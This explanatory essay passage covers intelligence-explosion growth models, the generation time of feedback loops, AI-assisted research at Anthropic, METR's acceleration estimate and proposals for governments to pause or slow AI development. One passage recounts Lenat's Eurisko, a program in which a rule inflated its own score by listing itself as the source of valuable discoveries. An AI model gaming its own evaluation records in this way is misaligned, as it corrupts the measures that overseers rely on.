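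The same condition follows from a standard model of economic growth, in which ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent p is below 1, say 0.3. If AIs do the research, better software also means more researchers. If twice as many researchers do twice as much work, this raises p by 1 to 1.3, which corresponds to returns of about 1.4.

Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, from the research group Epoch. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Because these figures come from years in which researchers also had more and more computing power for experiments, Eth and Davidson lowered their best guess for AI software to between 0.5 and 2. That range includes both fizzles and explosions, so it supports taking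 an explosion seriously but doesn't show that one would happen.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the EA Forum, goes further, arguing that the estimates rest on weak data and badly specified models. It recommends experiments that address the question directly.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger model that connects software with the rest of the economy. It adds feedback between different fields of research, and feedback in which higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produced a singularity within six years. A weak feedback loop in one field can therefore have a larger effect when it is connected to others.

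### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord agrees that such models can reach infinity, but shows that they do so partly because of their mathematical form. In the equation with I^p, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity, whereas other equations allow such growth without one.

A curve has a singularity if it reaches infinity in a finite time, which you can check by adding up the time needed for each small gain. With p = 2 and c = 0.5, a gain of dI takes dI/(0.5 × I²), and integrating this from 1 to infinity gives 2, the date found earlier. If the capability instead rises at a rate of I × log(I), the total time is infinite. Starting from 2, this curve reaches 6.6 at t = 1, 168 at t = 2, 1.1 million at t = 3 and 27 quadrillion at t = 4. It eventually overtakes every exponential, but it has no singularity because its value is finite at every date.

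Ord thinks such growth is possible if, for example, AI researchers learn from one another, so that each becomes slightly more productive as their number rises. He admits that few equations fall into this gap, and that growth could fall outside it if ideas get harder to find. He says this would be an interesting footnote on its own.

His second argument makes the gap much wider. The equations above assume that every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next one, but a company has to train a model before it can use it to build the next one, so capability rises in steps. Similarly, when a microphone picks up its own speaker from thirty metres away, the sound gets louder about every tenth of a second.

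Take p = 2 and c = 0.5 again, but let each trip around the loop last one unit of time. At t = 2, when the smooth curve becomes infinite, the capability has reached only 2.6. The next five loops take it to 6, 24, 324, 53,000 and 1.4 billion. It never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of loops can finish by any given time and each one adds a finite amount.

A feedback loop's generation time, the length of each loop, has to shrink for the loop to produce a mathematical singularity. Generation time also set the pace of Fermi's reactor. Somebody who watched only the doubling time would probably misjudge the example, where the average doubling time halves from the sixth loop to the seventh and keeps shrinking towards zero without producing a singularity.

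### How fast the loop must shorten

A feedback loop produces a mathematical singularity only if the generation time approaches zero quickly enough for infinitely many loops to fit into a finite time. Suppose the first loop takes two years and later loops get shorter in proportion to the machines' speed. If the tenth generation of machines is ten times as fast as the first, the hundredth a hundred times as fast, and so on, a million loops take about 29 years and the total has no limit. But if the tenth generation is a hundred times as fast, the hundredth ten thousand times, and so on, infinitely many loops take only 3.3 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec had noticed this difference around 1999.

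Ord proved that a capability growing with each feedback loop reaches a singularity if and only if all the loops together take a finite time and the capability eventually passes every finite level. He calls the time requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for puzzles about infinitely many steps. If a process meets this condition, adding 1 to the capability in each loop is enough to reach infinity.

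To show how sharp the boundary is, he compares two extreme processes. In the first, the loops take 1, 1/2, 1/3 units of time and so on, and each multiplies the capability A by 2^A. Starting from 1, the capability becomes 2, 8, 2,048 and, after the fourth loop, a number with 620 digits, but the process has no singularity. In the second, the loops shorten very slightly faster, and the nth loop adds only 1/n to the capability. This process has a singularity, although it has gained only 28 after a trillion loops.

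The comparison proves Ord's point about the mathematics, but it also shows that a singularity is a poor measure of danger, because the second process would be less dangerous to live through.

Eth and Davidson had anticipated part of his argument. They considered whether training time could be a bottleneck and concluded that it would probably delay a software explosion, not prevent it. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make it better. They argued that with enough repetitions, training runs could approach zero duration. Ord thinks that is very unlikely. Some loops are already short, such as an AI rewriting the software that surrounds it, which may take seconds. But these loops change only a small part of the system, and he expects them to run out of improvements unless the slower parts improve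 too.

Eth and Davidson also expected physical limits to end the acceleration and described their smooth curves as a simplification, which narrows the disagreement.

### Floors and ceilings

Ord is not sure that anybody in the field believes a capability will literally become infinite. Modellers usually claim only that such a curve might fit for a while, until some limit takes effect.

The most familiar limit is a ceiling on capability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several, from the available training data to the energy of a single star, and an explosion could stop at any of them before producing the most intelligent mind possible. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could lose a game to an opponent who starts with a big enough advantage.

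A ceiling on improvement prevents growth from becoming infinite but may hardly change how soon it happens. Forethought's figure of a trillionfold room for improvement in software equals about forty doublings. In Yudkowsky's series, the fortieth doubling would end about a tenth of a millisecond before the end of the four years.

A minimum generation time makes a bigger difference. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four doublings take three years and nine months, and the other 36 take nine more years. If the minimum is one day, all forty take about four years and one month. Neither case contains a singularity, but in the second, people would have barely more time than they would with one. It is therefore more practical to ask how short the loop can become than whether it can shrink to nothing.

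Ord considers it plausible that AI progress will go through four phases. First, human researchers improve AI at a roughly exponential rate. As AI takes over the work, the feedback loop gets shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the loop reaches its minimum length, growth is exponential again, though much faster than before. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off. The phase that looks like a singularity is thus a transition between two periods of exponential growth, which is close to Hanson's picture of history.

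Delays also make the fastest of the older scenarios less likely. In 2014 Bostrom described a fast takeoff as one in which AI goes from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Forethought now considers this very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training a leading model takes about three months.

Ord points out that even if the shape of the curve did not change, a constant tenfold speed-up would produce ten years' worth of progress every year, leaving companies and governments a tenth of the usual time to respond.

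A singularity would also be hard to recognise in advance. Suppose that some measure of AI rises by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern holds, the measure will grow about 310-fold in a year, and it will never become infinite. But the first few months would also fit a curve that does become infinite. A finite record can't show whether growth is singular unless you assume an equation, because the answer depends on everything the curve does later. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, which can at least be measured.

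*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI that is better at general tasks may not be better at the part of research that slows the rest down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists tasks for future work, including using real data to estimate the point at which acceleration would sustain itself.

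## Recursive self-improvement, from a program rewriting itself to AI-assisted research

AI systems now do a large share of the work of building their successors, so people can begin to measure the loops in Ord's models. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky popularised the phrase in the 2000s to describe a program that rewrites itself, but in 2026 people mostly use it for companies whose AI models help their researchers build better models.

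### A program that edits its own code

Yudkowsky's seed AI would read its own source code, find something to improve, write the change, test it and run the new version, all within one program. A cycle might take hours or even minutes, since nobody would have to build a factory or hire anyone.

Lenat's program Eurisko had already shown a difficulty with this plan: a self-improving program needs some way to tell real improvements from apparent ones, but it may be able to alter the records it uses to do so. Eurisko worked with rules of thumb, including rules for inventing and revising other rules, and kept a score of how useful each had been. Lenat found that one rule had earned a high score by adding its own name to the list of rules responsible for valuable discoveries.

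The plan also assumed that a program's intelligence would lie in code that a programmer could read. In a neural network it lies mostly in the weights, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training, and nobody can yet read them well enough to rewrite them like ordinary code. To get a much more capable model, a company usually changes its training methods or data and trains again on thousands of chips. Recursive improvement therefore depends on experiments, data centres and the people who pay for them.

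### Who and what is inside the loop

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet." The programmer Simon Willison defines it much more loosely as "when AI systems help train their successors" (Willison 2026). By that standard, recursive self-improvement began years ago, when Anthropic's staff first copied snippets of code from chatbots. In the title of Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), "RSI" refers to a stage still to come. People who agree on the facts can therefore still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has started.

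Under either definition, the loop differs from the one the institute had in mind:

| | Seed AI | AI research in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What improves | The program's own source code | The next model, and the tools around the present one |
| The "self" | One program | A company's staff, models and computers together |
| Time for one cycle | Perhaps minutes or hours | Usually months, since a large training run alone can take three |
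| Who can stop it | Whoever runs the program, if they notice in time | Company managers, chip suppliers, data-centre operators and governments |

More people can stop AI-assisted research than could stop a program rewriting itself, but competition gives each of them a reason not to. Anthropic writes that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was ahead. A useful pause would need several leading companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. Checking would be difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic said the world should have the option to pause, and that it expected to slow down or pause if its main competitors verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) overstated this position when it reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause.

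Stan (2026) reported in September, in *The window for action may close*, that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models. The pause was short, and OpenAI resumed training on 1 October.

### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If coding used to take half of an engineer's day and now goes eight times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast.

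In March, 130 of Anthropic's research staff estimated how much more they produced with the company's best model than they would have without AI. The median estimate was four times as much, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says a literal fourfold gain would mean that AI was as useful as making every employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking, and calls this very unlikely.

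In the test most like a seed AI, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without changing the results. Claude achieved a speed-up of about three times in May 2025 and about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. Unlike a seed AI, Claude is not rewriting itself, and Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves.

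In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

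Choosing what to work on remains AI's weak point. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude models what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% five months earlier. This sample favored the models because it included only human mistakes. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

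Anthropic also presents the length of tasks that AI can complete as evidence of acceleration, since it now doubles about every four months instead of every seven. The company's own examples rise from four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and twelve hours a year after that. The first gain is 22-fold and the second eightfold, so the examples don't show progress speeding up, though three models are too few to determine whether it is.

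### METR's estimate

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they did not try out the unreleased models themselves.

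The public part of the estimate uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. In its main analysis, they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

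Based on this and evidence that the team could not publish, most of its members concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, so if the pace exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but one researcher told the team that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

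Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said these details could help other developers go faster, which is plausible, since methods that sped up research at one company might work at another. Mowshowitz concluded that METR had found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

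In May, METR (2026) criticised a risk report from Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research without fully automating it. By November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

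In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that doubling overall progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Suppose that half of earlier progress came from more training compute and half from better software. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Software research also needs computers for experiments. In a simple model where labour and computers matter equally, tripling research output takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimated the required speed-up at four to nine times at first, rising to perhaps ten as the easier ideas ran out.

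In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about twelve times faster. They voted with emoji, so the polls are only weak support for the calculation. The calculation is also sensitive to its assumptions. If labour counts for two-thirds of software research instead of half, tripling the output takes about five times as much labour. But Cotra's main point holds under any of these assumptions, and it explains how researchers could feel that AI had transformed their work while their company's progress only doubled.

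### What is the "self"?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked what the "self" in the phrase refers to, since someone or something has to judge whether each change is an improvement. In mathematics and coding, a computer can often check the answer automatically, and companies have trained their models heavily on such tasks. Salvaggio accepted that the resulting gains were real but saw no reason to expect equal gains in the other abilities that research needs. He compared a closed loop with no fresh input to a microphone picking up its own speaker, and argued that copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas.

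He cited an experiment in which AI agents received the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to a major AI conference. The agents designed and ran their own studies, and the researchers who had written the papers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did the rest of the research badly. They kept following approaches that had obviously failed instead of starting again.

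Salvaggio also wrote that Anthropic had commissioned METR's assessment. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic had answered the objection about judgment five months earlier. It argued that entirely new ideas come years apart and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, people could do that while it did everything else. If choosing problems is 5% of the work, each researcher could direct up to twenty times as much research, given enough computers to run it. Anthropic added that AI might eventually acquire judgment too, just as it had learned to explain jokes.

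This is a good reply to the claim that the loop can't work without machine judgment. A feedback loop doesn't need a "self". A company that uses its models to build better models is in the same kind of loop as the people with brain-computer interfaces in the institute's own example. Salvaggio's argument about the evidence is stronger, because METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers. He is also right that "self-improvement" is a misleading name for a process that still involves thousands of people.

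### The warning of September 2026

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) asked what would happen if the human share of AI R&D kept shrinking. The 22 authors include neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity.

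Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Because this definition concerns speed, such an explosion, unlike Good's, could in principle begin and end below the human level, though they expect superhuman systems to result. The definition sets no exact threshold. Two years of progress in twelve months, roughly METR's estimate, would literally compress years into months, but Chan and colleagues write that AI's contribution had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion.

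They argue that a leading company, which now employs thousands of researchers, could run the equivalent of millions on its computers once AI systems match experts at similar running costs. Better systems would then enlarge that workforce further. Using estimates of how quickly research produces improvements in three areas of AI, they calculate that full automation could make progress ten times faster than today's within about a year and a half.

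That calculation assumes that the returns stay constant and nothing else gets in the way. The estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which calls the data weak. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the gaps, including that nobody knows whether larger models need proportionally larger experiments. If they do, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone can't produce an explosion.

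They ask governments to do three things, the first of which is to collect information. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI workers. Governments might also place auditors inside the companies. Anthropic redacted some figures of this kind from METR's assessment, but a government could receive them in confidence without helping a competitor.

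Governments should also develop ways to slow the process down, such as safety requirements for continued development, isolated computer networks, procedures for halting particular work in data centres, and international agreements that countries can verify. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper, mentions "a speed limit on capabilities growth". Regulators could enforce such a limit only with an accepted measure of capability, so they would face the same problem of scale as Chalmers. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government might abuse such powers by slowing every company except a favoured one.

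Finally, they want society to prepare before an intelligence explosion starts, because normal lawmaking would be too slow during one. Governments would need emergency plans for mass unemployment or loss of control over AI, and legal limits on their own use of AI.

### Altman's singularity

While these researchers wrote about an intelligence explosion, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, returned to the older word "singularity". His June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." "Event horizon" draws on the idea of the singularity as a limit on prediction, and "takeoff" draws on the idea of an intelligence explosion.

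The rest of the essay fits accelerating change better. Altman made dated forecasts, including robots that do useful work in the physical world by 2027, and predicted that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. Someone who took the event horizon literally could not make such predictions. He described progress as a smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, much as Kurzweil does. He called AI-assisted research only "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI that updates its own code without help.

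In July 2026 Altman said on the podcast *Relentless* that humanity is now living through the arrival of the singularity, according to the Russian technology site Hi-News.ru's *Что такое технологическая сингулярность и почему о ней снова заговорили* (2026). The site describes the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself without human help. If Altman meant that, he was wrong, because METR found later that year that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. He more likely meant what he had meant in 2025, a gradual acceleration driven mainly by AI. He has a reasonable case for that, though it is a much less dramatic claim than his wording suggests.

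### Has it happened?

Judged by the evidence of December 2026, the four meanings of "singularity" give different answers:

| Meaning | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Creation of smarter-than-human minds | Impossible to decide as worded |
| Limit on prediction | Strong form not met, mild form too vague to decide |
| Accelerating change | Met within AI, but not for human life as a whole |
| Intelligence explosion | Not met, though a feedback loop exists |

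The institute's definition is the hardest to apply. Superhuman skill in one field can't be enough, because Deep Blue's win at chess would then have counted as the singularity. AI has since solved famous open problems that had defeated the best mathematicians, which looks like intelligence beyond the human level, and mathematics is a far broader test than chess. But Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish, and the institute never said in how many respects a mind had to surpass people. It also said that speed alone didn't count, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a proof came from better thinking or from a lot of fast thinking.

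The institute expected a smarter-than-human mind to come first and strengthen the feedback loop. Instead, the loop has begun to speed up research while people still argue about whether such a mind exists.

Forecasters have made only ordinary mistakes in predicting AI progress. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's estimate is higher but close enough to compare with Greenblatt's, which would make no sense if the future had become absolutely unpredictable. Vinge's milder claim, that progress would become harder to understand, may well be true of some recent work, but he gave no way to test it.

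Accelerating change has the best claim to have arrived, but only if the term refers to AI research. The transformation of human life that Kurzweil's definition requires hasn't happened. Anthropic itself points out that more intelligence can't reveal a drug's effects over decades of use or bring forward an election.

In Good's intelligence explosion, machines do the designing, whereas today's models help people design better models. METR's interviewees described only "signs of life" of important work that AI does alone. A doubled rate of progress could occur in a loop that meets Yudkowsky's condition for an explosion or in one that will fizzle out. The evidence Anthropic redacted includes details of bottlenecks that might help distinguish the two.
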